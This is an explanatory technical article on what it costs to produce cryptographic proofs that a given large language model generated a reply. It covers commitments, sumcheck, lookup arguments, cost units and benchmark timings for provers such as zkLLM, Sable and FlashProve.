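# What it costs to prove a large language model's output, compared with what it costs to serve it

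## What does a proof of an LLM's answer show, and how is its cost counted?

A cryptographic proof of inference is a file that lets anyone check, on an ordinary computer, that a particular large language model (LLM) produced a given reply. Inference means running a trained model. The model's provider sends the proof with the reply or some time later. The person checking it does not need the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training, also called parameters) or the hardware to run the model. Computing the proof takes the provider far more work than computing the reply.

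*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) traces such proofs from networks that classify images to zkLLM, a system that in 2024 reached language models with 13 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Anthropic had released FlashProve, an open-source prototype it had tried on a model with 400 billion parameters. Proofs for large models therefore exist, but it is much less clear whether a provider could afford them in daily service, and for how many of its replies.

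### Why a user cannot tell which model replied

Most programs that use an LLM send a prompt to an API, an address on the internet, and get back only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent design for proving replies from commercial APIs, lists ways a provider could save money. The provider could send the request to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, store the weights at lower precision than it advertises, skip layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, or return an old reply to a similar question. A client who sees only the text is unlikely to notice any of these if the provider does them rarely enough.

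Resellers are the best-documented case. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, often to customers in regions where the official companies do not sell. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and audited three closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API, while the endpoints that the three resellers sold under the same name answered about 37% correctly. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested failed a fingerprint test, which sends crafted prompts to an endpoint and compares the replies with those of known models.

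For some endpoints, the fingerprint matched a specific other model, but such a match is only probabilistic evidence. Zhang and colleagues say that it supports a claim about which model is running but does not prove it, and that a poor score alone does not identify the cause. An endpoint that passes this week may also run something else next week. A customer therefore has grounds for suspicion but cannot establish which model produced any single reply.

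The simpler remedies do not help the client of a closed provider much. A signed receipt, as Song points out, is a statement by the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. Re-execution, or running the model again and comparing the results, requires the weights, which a company that sells access to a secret model will not share. Special chips can attest to the software they run, but the client then has to trust the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof avoids all three problems but requires extra computing.

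Besides customers, outside evaluators and regulators have an interest in these proofs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities cannot confirm that the public gets the same model. Constantin mentions that regulators might want to check that a provider serves only models they have approved. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that proofs could be one of several tools for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

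Providers also have reason to check what leaves their servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider an attacker inside a provider's systems who smuggles out the model's weights disguised as ordinary replies. Such leaks are hard to prevent by limiting traffic when servers emit about a terabyte of text a day, so the researchers propose comparing each reply with what the model would have generated from the same random seed. A provider can do this without a cryptographic proof because it has the weights. Demand for proofs comes mainly from people without access to the weights.

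### The life of a proof

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The provider commits to its weights, a user sends a prompt, the provider computes a proof for its reply, and the user checks the proof. The provider is called the prover, and whoever checks the proof is called the verifier.

A commitment is a short fingerprint of a large body of data that prevents the prover from changing the data afterwards. A common way to make one is with a Merkle tree. The provider cuts an encoded version of the weights into blocks and computes a hash of each block, a short value that changes unpredictably if any part of the block changes. It then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. The provider publishes that value before it serves anyone. Later it can reveal or use chosen parts of the data and show that they match the fingerprint.

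The model is then served much as usual. An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, it reads all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. During decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the ones before it. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and route each token through only a few of them. The weights that a token uses are its active parameters. Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model on which Anthropic tried FlashProve, has 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion are active, according to Pogorelec.

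Gong and colleagues note that a provider can return the reply at once and compute the proof later, either from saved intermediate values or by repeating the computation. By then the whole reply is known, so the prover can treat the prompt and reply as one sequence instead of starting over for each generated token.

To make the proof, the provider expresses the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. Ordinary LLMs use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly from one run to the next, so most provers work with an integer model, a version of the model rewritten in exact whole-number arithmetic. The prover then gathers all the intermediate values in the equations, called the witness, and shows that they satisfy the equations.

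Two techniques do most of this. Nearly all the arithmetic in an LLM is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum:

c<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>ik</sub> b<sub>kj</sub>

The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2<sup>n</sup> terms to n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial that must agree with the previous round. A prover that starts from a false total will almost certainly fail one of these checks, because it can't predict the random numbers. Other steps, such as rounding or softmax (the function that turns a list of scores into proportions), are awkward to write as sums and products. For these the prover uses a lookup argument, which shows that each pair of input and output in its witness appears in a fixed table of all valid pairs. *Infrastructure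 for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) treats commitments, sumcheck and lookups as the recurring parts of nearly every proof of this kind.

The prover produces the proof without a live exchange with the verifier. It uses a standard technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, to derive each "random" number by hashing everything in the proof so far. The result is a single file, which the verifier feeds to a program together with the commitment, the prompt and the reply. The program then accepts or rejects the proof.

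### What a valid proof certifies

Solberg writes the claim as an equation, y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, x the prompt, W the weights that the public commitment fixes, F the exact procedure for running the model, and r a random seed. The statement has to fix the seed too, because LLMs usually pick each token partly by chance, and a provider that could choose its own seed could keep trying seeds until it got a reply it liked.

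A proof system is sound if a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. The analysis of Sable, the prover that Solberg's paper presents, gives a soundness error of 2<sup>−103</sup> per round of the protocol. A proof has zero knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, which keeps the model's weights secret. FlashProve has both properties. Sable's proofs are sound, but each one reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

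A proof shows only that the model ran correctly, and a provider can prove this even when the model states a falsehood or gives dangerous instructions. Song also excludes the accuracy of any outside tool the model consulted, and cases where the model itself stops reasoning sooner than it might have.

A proof also doesn't establish that the committed model is good, or even that it is the one advertised. Gong and colleagues stress that the guarantee is relative to the committed weights, not to any outside reference, and they show that a provider can commit to weights that take far less computing to run than the model's declared size suggests. Someone therefore has to link the commitment to a model that customers would want. For an open-weight model, anyone can in principle do this by downloading the weights, converting them in the prescribed way and recomputing the commitment, at least if it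 contains no secret randomness. For a closed model, an evaluator could demand proofs during testing, and customers could then check their own replies against the same commitment to confirm that they have the model the evaluator tested. That confirmation is probably the most useful thing a proof can offer them.

The equation also concerns the integer model. Solberg writes that in Sable's case the statement does not involve the original model from which the integer version derives, so a provider has to report separately how much accuracy was lost in the conversion.

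A proof also doesn't show which hardware was used. Song describes the guarantee as possession of a consistent record of the computation, whichever chip carried it out. This matters most for the regulator. A valid proof for one reply shows that an approved model can produce that reply, but not what the provider's other chips were doing at the time. To rule out unapproved models, a regulator would need proofs for everything the chips produced, or some other record of how they were used.

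### Units of cost

Published papers report proving costs in several units, and an invented example shows how they relate. Suppose a provider rents a GPU (the kind of chip most LLMs run on) for $3.60 an hour. The GPU takes 100 seconds to prove a request of 1,000 tokens, prompt and reply together, on a model with 10 billion active parameters. Serving the same request without a proof would take 2 seconds of GPU time.

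| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per token covered | 100 s ÷ 1,000 tokens | 0.1 s |
| Picoseconds per parameter and token | 100 s ÷ (1,000 tokens × 10 billion parameters) | 10 ps |
| Overhead factor | 100 s of proving ÷ 2 s of serving | 50 |
| Dollars per million tokens | $3.60 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × 10 tokens per second) | $100 |

The last row applies the general conversion:

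dollars per million tokens = GPU price per hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens proved per second)

If the prover uses several GPUs, the price is the total for all of them. The same formula gives the cost of serving. At 500 tokens per second, serving a million tokens costs $2. Proving them costs $100, and this cost ratio of 50 matches the overhead factor. They match only if proving and serving run on equally expensive hardware.

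Proving time per token depends heavily on the size of the model. Dividing it by the number of parameters removes most of that dependence, so provers for small and large models can be compared in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. The count should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Dividing by all 400 billion of Maverick's parameters, rather than the 17 billion that a token uses, would make its prover look more than 20 times faster. The unit is still imperfect because attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, takes more work as the text gets longer, while the parameter count stays the same. Solberg puts attention at about half of the total work at 16,384 tokens.

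The overhead factor depends on what the proving time is compared with. Constantin gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Song gives nearly the same range but is more exact about the baseline, describing it as a multiple of prefill time. Decode generally takes more GPU time per token than prefill, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for each step, so the same prover would have a smaller overhead factor compared with a service that mostly writes long replies.

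Xia and colleagues convert published results into seconds per token, but warn that the figures are not directly comparable because hardware, security level and input length differ. The number of tokens is also sometimes uncertain. For one system, zkGPT, they had to infer the input length from the size of its matrices.

A price per token can also mislead in a less obvious way, because it depends on which tokens are counted. Tokens covered are all the prompt and reply tokens whose processing the proof accounts for. Reply tokens checked are those that the proof shows to be the model's own output, and there may be far fewer of them. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks one, the token the model ranks highest after that window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser criterion. A Sable proof checks the whole reply, including where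 it stops. In the invented case, a proof covering 1,000 tokens costs 10 cents. If 900 of those tokens are prompt and the proof checks all 100 reply tokens, the price is $100 per million tokens covered and $1,000 per million reply tokens checked. If the proof checks only one reply token, the price is 10 cents for that token.

The provider commits to the weights once per model, not once per request. Pogorelec reports that this takes 39 minutes for FlashProve, and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. (The limit comes from keeping the weights hidden; Sable's plain commitment has no limit.) Spread over all 16 million requests, the 39 minutes come to a negligible 0.15 milliseconds or so each. A provider that proves only a hundred replies before replacing the model spends about 23 seconds of commitment time on each.

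## Why does proving a token cost more than computing it?

A prover commits to the model's weights once, but must repeat the rest of its work for every request. It spends more of its time on the steps between matrix products, such as rounding and softmax, and on committing to the numbers those steps produce, than on the matrix products themselves. Matrix products make up nearly all of an LLM's arithmetic, but they can be proved with fairly little work.

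### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Sumcheck lets the verifier test this as follows.

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to blend the four entries of C into one number. The 2 gives the rows of C the weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. The 3 gives the columns the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The blend is 19 × 2 − 22 × 3 − 43 × 4 + 50 × 6 = 100.
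2. The prover blends the rows of A with the same row weights, which gives (5, 6), and the columns of B with the same column weights, which gives (8, 10). If C is correct, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 100, and it does.
3. The prover draws a straight line through each pair. The line 5 + t takes the values 5 and 6 at t = 0 and t = 1, and the line 8 + 2t takes the values 8 and 10. The prover sends the product of the two lines, g(t) = 40 + 18t + 2t<sup>2</sup>, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
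4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The prover now only has to show that the lines reach 9 and 16 at t = 4, since 9 × 16 = 144.

The 9 is a combination of the entries of A alone, and the 16 is a combination of the entries of B alone, so the claim about the product is now two claims, one about A and one about B.

If a prover changed the 50 in C to 51, the blend would become 106, and the prover would need a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 106. That polynomial cannot be the true one, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. In a real proof, the verifier draws its numbers from a set of about 2<sup>124</sup>, so the chance that it draws one of those points is negligible.

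The verifier of an LLM's reply does not have these matrices. Solberg describes a proof that runs backwards through the model, from the reply to the prompt. The claim about C comes from the step after the product, and the claim about A passes to the step before the product. The verifier checks the claim about B against the weight commitment.

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix in the ordinary way takes m × k × n multiplications. The sumcheck prover's work grows only with m × k + k × n, the number of entries in the two inputs. Solberg's main test model is Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32.5 billion parameters. Processing 4,096 tokens with it includes multiplying a 4,096 × 5,120 matrix by a 5,120 × 27,648 matrix, which takes about 580 billion multiplications. The two inputs have only 163 million entries, about 3,600 times fewer. The prover performs several operations per entry,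 so the actual saving is somewhat smaller, but still very large.

The prover has to run the model to get C, but it can do so at close to normal speed. Sable's prover computes each layer three times, because recomputing the intermediate values is easier than storing them. At 42 milliseconds per layer, this takes about 8 seconds of a 92.5-second proof.

### Arithmetic in a finite field

The example used ordinary whole numbers, but a real proof calculates in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers below a large prime p, with sums and products wrapping around at p as hours do on a clock. Using a finite field keeps numbers from growing over many rounds and makes exact division possible.

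AI chips are poorly suited to such arithmetic. They owe most of their speed to tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Xia and colleagues note that provers based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, that newer provers use 31 to 64 bits, and that until very recently provers on GPUs did not use the tensor cores. They also profiled individual operations on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Sumcheck reached the limit on how many integer instructions the chip can issue, while lookups lost time because parallel threads had to wait for one another.

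Sable uses a 31-bit prime. A cheating prover would have too good a chance of guessing a 31-bit random number, so Sable draws its random numbers from a larger field, in which each element consists of four 31-bit numbers. Multiplying two of these elements takes 16 ordinary multiplications. Solberg measured 371 billion multiplications per second in the larger field on the GPU. When the same GPU ran the integer model without proving anything, it read a prompt of about 4,080 tokens in 1.3 seconds, doing about 100 trillion multiplications per second. Redoing all the model's multiplications in the larger field would take about six minutes, but sumcheck makes it unnecessary to redo them.

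Wrapping around p can also make a false equation between ordinary integers hold in the field, so the prover has to show that its numbers stay too small to wrap. This is a constant concern in a 31-bit field, where a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>, about a quarter of p. A 256-bit field leaves ample room, but each multiplication in it takes more computation.

Floating-point arithmetic would take far more work to prove than integer arithmetic, because the proof would have to account for the exponent and rounding of every operation. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared the two for one token, using only the seven products with weight matrices in one of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. With 16-bit integers, proving took 95 seconds on DeepProve, a publicly available prover. With floating-point numbers, they estimated it would take 33.9 hours.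 They extrapolated that estimate from eight columns of each matrix and used a different proof system, so the factor of nearly 1,300 does not isolate the effect of the number format. Even so, the gap is wide enough to explain why provers work with integer models.

Once a model uses integers, lowering their precision makes it cheaper to serve but barely reduces proving time. Yoon and colleagues varied the precision of the weights and activations (the values passed between steps) from 8 to 16 bits in three versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For the smallest version, the average proving time stayed between 103 and 109 seconds. An 8-bit number takes up one field element, just as a 16-bit number does, and needs the same lookups.

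Higher precision increases proving time once the numbers become too large for the field or the lookup tables. Attention computes its scores from vectors called queries and keys. Widening these from 8 to 12 bits in Sable would add a rounding step for every score, which Solberg estimates would raise proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

### Rounding, softmax and lookups

A matrix product yields numbers too large for the next step, so the integer model scales them down and rounds them. Suppose the product gives 1,003 and the model divides by 16, which gives about 62.7 and rounds to 63. To prove this, the prover commits to the answer c = 63 and shows that 1,003 + 8 − 16c lies between 0 and 15. The expression equals 3 for c = 63, 19 for c = 62 and −13 for c = 64, so only the right answer passes. The prover looks up 3 in a table of permitted values to show that it is in range.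 Another lookup limits the size of c itself, so that a huge number cannot pass by wrapping around p.

Sable proves its lookups by a method called LogUp. Suppose the prover looks up 3, 3 and 5. It states that it used the entry 3 twice and the entry 5 once, and the verifier picks a random number Z and checks that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry in use. If the prover had looked up 19, which is not in the table, the left side would contain a fraction with no match on the right. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until one fraction remains. It proves each level of additions with another sumcheck. Because Z comes from the larger field, the prover does most of this work with the slower kind of multiplication. A table lookup that is trivial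 for an ordinary program therefore takes the prover a long series of field operations.

The table's size matters only if the prover makes few lookups. Yoon and colleagues varied two of the tables for the smallest GPT-2, which needed 0.82 million direct lookups. Proving took 103 to 105 seconds with tables of 256 or 65,536 entries, but 266 seconds with tables of 16.8 million. Sable's table has 67 million rows, but a 4,096-token proof makes about 108 billion lookups in it, so the table itself accounts for little of the proving work.

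Sable needs one committed value and two lookups for most rounded outputs. For softmax, it needs one of each for every attention score. Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has 40 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, and each head has a score for every pair of tokens. The feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, has 27,648 channels, and each channel needs six lookups per token. Multiplying Solberg's counts by the model's dimensions shows that, at 4,096 tokens, about 40% of all lookups are in the feed-forward parts and about 20% are in softmax.

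### Committing and opening

The prover doesn't have to commit to the result of a matrix product, because sumcheck turns any claim about the result into claims about the product's inputs. It can't do this for a rounded number or a softmax output, so it has to commit to those values before it learns the random Z, or it could choose them to fit Z. Sable's prover encodes each batch of values with an error-correcting code that doubles its length, then hashes the result into a Merkle tree. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to 2<sup>28</sup> numbers, about 1.1 gigabytes, and proving one claim about them took 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU. Sable commits to about 300 times as many new values for one 4,096-token request, though it does so on a GPU.

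The sumchecks end with claims like the one in the example, that a certain combination of B's entries equals 16. The prover must then open the commitment, which means proving that the committed data give that value. For the weights, the prover must go through all 32.5 billion numbers again in every proof, even though it committed to them long before.

Xia and colleagues measured opening times in VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). For a model with 7 billion parameters, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048.

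### One request in numbers

The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. For 4,096 tokens, that is 2 × 32.5 billion × 4,096, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, not counting the products inside attention. The other counts below are Solberg's.

| Quantity in one proof of 4,096 tokens | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations in the model | 2.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 65 billion |
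| Lookups | 1.08 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 26 million |
| New committed values | 8.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 20 million |
| Committed weights, reused in every proof | 3.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | – |

There is only about one lookup for every 2,500 operations, but each lookup takes much longer than an operation. Before building Sable, Solberg used the speed of the hardware to estimate how long each kind of work would take. By these estimates, the GPU takes roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> seconds per lookup and 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> seconds per committed value. Running the integer model takes about 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds per operation. A lookup therefore takes about as long as 30,000 operations, and a committed value about as long as 40,000.

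Multiplying by the counts in the table gives estimates of about 16 seconds each for lookups and new commitments, while the model itself reads the tokens in 1.3 seconds. The finished prover took 2.45 times as long as Solberg had predicted for the whole proof, partly because each layer involves about 3,800 tiny sumcheck rounds that have to run one after another. In Sable, then, most of the proving time goes to the values between the matrix products, although computing them is a very small part of the model's arithmetic.

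### Measured cost shares

Timings from another prover are consistent with this. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove how well a committed model scores on test sequences that an auditor chooses, which requires proving one pass of the model over them. They timed the main operations for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and sequences of 512 tokens. Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time. The sumchecks for all the products with weight matrices took roughly a tenth of the total, 4.1 to 6.0 seconds out of 41 to 59. The totals are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial data, not timings of complete proofs, and they leave out the time to commit to the weights.

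Softmax takes a smaller share in Sable, which needs only one lookup per score and skips nearly all the scores between a token and later tokens, since the model ignores them. Solberg profiled one layer's main proving pass, which runs after the pass that makes the commitments. At 4,096 tokens the main pass took 0.90 seconds, including 0.12 for softmax, 0.13 for the feed-forward part, 0.10 for combining claims for the openings and 0.27 for preparing data. At 16,384 tokens softmax took 1.25 of the 4.22 seconds.

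Xia and colleagues broke down the running time of six provers and found that no single category of work dominates in all of them. The table gives the main shares for five of them.

| Prover and task | Main shares of proving time |
|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | opening 36%, witness generation 32% |
| zkLLM, the same layer, 2,048 tokens | witness generation 44%, opening 26% |
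| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step, 7 billion parameters | opening 47% at 64 tokens and 26% at 2,048; lookups 27–39% |
| DeepProve, a model with 270 million parameters | commitment 18–25%, opening 5–9%, sumchecks and lookups not separable 45–63% |
| Expander, one transformer layer | sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one feed-forward block | commitment 56%, witness generation 14% |

Expander proves the whole layer as a chain of sumchecks, including the steps that other provers handle with lookups. Its 80–85% figure therefore covers much more than matrix products and need not contradict the claim that sumcheck takes little compute.

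The zkLLM figures are an exception because the matrix products themselves take a lot of computation in that design. Witness generation recomputes the model, including these products, in field arithmetic, and zkLLM does this with numbers of about 256 bits. Sable avoids most of this extra computation by choosing its integers so that ordinary 8-bit matrix hardware can compute the products exactly.

### Larger models, longer texts and batches

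If every layer of a model becomes twice as wide, the number of weights roughly quadruples, but the number of values between the matrix products only doubles. Proving time should therefore grow more slowly than the parameter count. Liang and colleagues report this for fourteen models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. At 512 tokens, the largest model had 104 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only 8.3 times as long to prove, 131 seconds instead of 16. They interpolated the proving time for softmax and similar steps from measurements at other sizes, so the factor of 8.3 is approximate. The one-time commitment to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so its time grew roughly in proportion to model size.

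In these figures, the largest model takes about a twelfth as much proving time per parameter as the smallest, with the same prover and hardware. A system tested only on small models will therefore look slower by this measure than it would on a large one.

Text length has opposite effects on the cost per token for very short and very long texts. With very short texts, most of the proving work is on the weights, so extra tokens add little proving time. When Yoon and colleagues proved GPT-2 on inputs of 4 to 32 tokens, the number of intermediate values rose 8.4-fold over that range, but proving time rose only about 1.8-fold. A cost per token measured on such short inputs is therefore a poor guide to the cost for requests of thousands of tokens.

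Attention accounts for more of the proving work as texts get longer. Each attention head scores S(S + 1)/2 pairs in a sequence of S tokens, so a sequence four times as long needs about 16 times as many scores. In Sable, lookups per token rise from 26 million at 4,096 tokens to 44 million at 16,384, and softmax accounts for nearly half of them at the longer length.

Solberg's tests isolated this effect by keeping the total number of tokens the same. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four sequences of 4,096 tokens in a single proof. A provider will therefore pay more per token to prove long conversations than short ones.

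Proving several sequences together takes less time per token, because they share the weight openings and the lookup-table work, and because larger batches keep the GPU busier. Four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 2.74 times as long as one, or about 31% less time per token. Sable's batches can't get much larger on the same hardware, since a proof of eight such sequences ran out of GPU memory. They are also unsuitable for mixing customers, because the verifier needs every prompt in the batch, so each customer would see the others' requests.

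### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token skips most of the experts, so the prover has far fewer values to account for than in an ordinary model of the same size. But the prover must still open the commitment to all the weights, including those of skipped experts, and proving attention takes as much work as in an ordinary model. The proof must also show that each token went to the right experts.

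Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.3 billion. Solberg compared it with Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family in which every token uses all the parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B, but proving 4,096 tokens still took a third as many lookups and 70% as much time.

Dividing the proving times in Solberg's comparison by the number of tokens and by the total or active parameters gives the following, in picoseconds:

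| Model, prover and sequences per proof | Per total parameter and token | Per active parameter and token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable, 1 × 4,096 tokens | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Sable, 4 × 4,096 tokens | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable, 1 × 4,096 tokens | 0.68 | 6.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable, 4 × 4,096 tokens | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve, 24 × 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.56 |

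With one sequence per proof, Sable's mixture of experts costs about as much to prove per total parameter as Qwen2.5-32B, and nine times as much per active parameter. Batching helps the mixture of experts more because the sequences share the work on the weights, which is a larger part of its proof. Proving four sequences took 2.15 times as long as proving one, compared with 2.74 times for Qwen2.5-32B.

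FlashProve's result for Maverick shows that a mixture of experts need not be expensive to prove per active parameter. FlashProve used a different GPU from Sable, and its proofs also hide the weights, which should add to the cost. Its larger batch can explain only part of the difference, because Sable's four-sequence proof covers two-thirds as many tokens and still costs six times as much per active parameter. FlashProve's shorter sequences, which require little attention computation, and Maverick's size probably explain part of the rest. Maverick has about 16 billion active parameters per token, so the costs that do not depend on the experts are spread over more work.

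## What did the first proofs of billion-parameter models cost?

An early proof of a single word from a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 90 hours, according to a report by the start-up Modulus Labs cited in Li, Liang and Dong's *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*. The paper gives neither the hardware nor the length of the prompt. *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the proof-system company Polyhedra, identifies the model as GPT-2, which reads at most 1,024 tokens. If the prompt was that long, the proof took about 210,000 picoseconds per parameter and token, and a shorter prompt would make the figure higher.

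*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) cut the time to minutes. It proved a pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one GPU, or about 30 picoseconds per parameter per token. That is roughly 7,000 times less than the Modulus Labs figure, though better hardware may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues also compared zkLLM with an earlier prover, zkML, on the same machine. zkML ran out of memory on models larger than GPT-2, so they estimated its times for those. By those estimates, zkLLM was about 50 times faster.

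### How zkLLM proves lookups and attention

zkLLM proves matrix products with sumcheck, as later provers do. Its new parts are tlookup, a lookup argument designed for GPUs, and zkAttn, a method for proving attention.

tlookup rests on the same equation between two sums of fractions as Sable's lookups. Instead of adding the fractions in pairs, zkLLM computes every fraction separately, commits to the full list and uses a sumcheck to show that the fractions are correct and that the two sums agree. No fraction depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once, whereas many earlier lookup arguments had to work through their entries in order. The drawback is that the prover has to commit to an extra value for each lookup.

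To prove a function such as an activation, the prover must show that each output is correct for its input. It multiplies the output by a random number, adds the input, and looks up the result in a table computed the same way from valid input-output pairs. A wrong pair has only a negligible chance of matching an entry.

Sun and colleagues scale numbers up by 2<sup>16</sup> to turn them into integers, so most steps must scale a result back down. A single table that both scaled down a 32-bit input and applied the activation to it would need 4.3 billion rows. Instead, they split the input into a rounded quotient and a remainder, and look each up in a table of 65,536 rows.

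Softmax is harder, because each output depends on a whole row of attention scores, and no table could list every possible row. zkAttn avoids needing such a table in three steps. Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1 and 0.

1. The prover subtracts a constant from the whole row, chosen so that the exponentials of the new scores add up to 1. Here the constant is about 2.408, which leaves −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Their exponentials, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, are the softmax outputs, and the prover has no division to prove.
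2. The prover splits each new score into digits, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For the last score, exp(−2) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.008) = 0.135 × 0.670 × 0.992 = 0.090. Each factor comes from its own small table.
3. The prover does not show how it found the constant. It shows only that the outputs in each row add up to 1, because a wrong constant would make the total too large or too small.

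The total in the third step can't be exactly 1 after rounding, so the verifier accepts a small deviation, which gives the prover a little freedom in choosing the constant. Sun and colleagues set the allowed deviation so that the total error in the softmax output is about 1%, which they compare to the rounding error of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

In the tests, each attention score had five digits, each with 65,536 possible values. The three lowest digits barely affect the result, so the prover treats their factors as 1 and only shows that the digits are in range. Each score still needs at least five lookups, compared with one in Sable.

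The commitments use an elliptic curve, which keeps the weights hidden and the proofs small but requires slow arithmetic on numbers of about 254 bits.

### The published times

Sun and colleagues used 12 CPU cores and one Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. They tested two families of open-weight models from Meta, OPT and LLaMA-2, on 2,048-token samples of web text. The table shows five of their eight models.

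| Model | Commitment, once per model | Proving one pass | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 147 kB | 0.90 s |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.71 s |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |

For LLaMA-2-13B, proving took 0.39 seconds for each token the proof covered. Commitment time rose 108-fold from the smallest OPT model to the largest, while proving time rose less than tenfold. Tests by Liang and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Memory use peaked at 23.1 GB, so the job fitted on a common data-centre GPU.

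Converting the models to integers barely affected their quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528 for LLaMA-2-13B.

### Later runs of the same code

Two other groups have since timed zkLLM's public code on LLaMA-2-7B, with very different results. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) used zkLLM as a baseline for its own, weaker kind of check. Xia and colleagues timed a single layer and multiplied that time by 32, the number of layers in the model.

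| Run | GPU | Input length | Proving time, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 2,048 tokens | 620 s |
| Anchuri and colleagues | RTX 3090 | not stated | 388 s |
| Xia and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | 2,048 tokens | about 1,530 s (32 × 47.8 s) |

Surprisingly, the RTX 3090, a consumer card, took 37% less time in the rerun than the A100 took in the original test (388 seconds compared with 620). A shorter input could explain much of the difference, since the time per layer fell by 30% when Xia and colleagues halved the input to 1,024 tokens. Only the rerun's proving time is clearly a new measurement. Anchuri and colleagues took the proof size from the original paper, and their verification time of 2.36 seconds is identical to the published one.

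Xia and colleagues report taking roughly 1.9 times the published time, but they compare their 7-billion-parameter model with the 803 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B. Their run took about 2.5 times as long as the 620 seconds for the model of the same size. They used artificial weights, a slower version of the A100 and a server shared with other users, and they present the 1.9 figure as context, not as a replication. Proving a layer took 249 times as long as running it normally on the same GPU.

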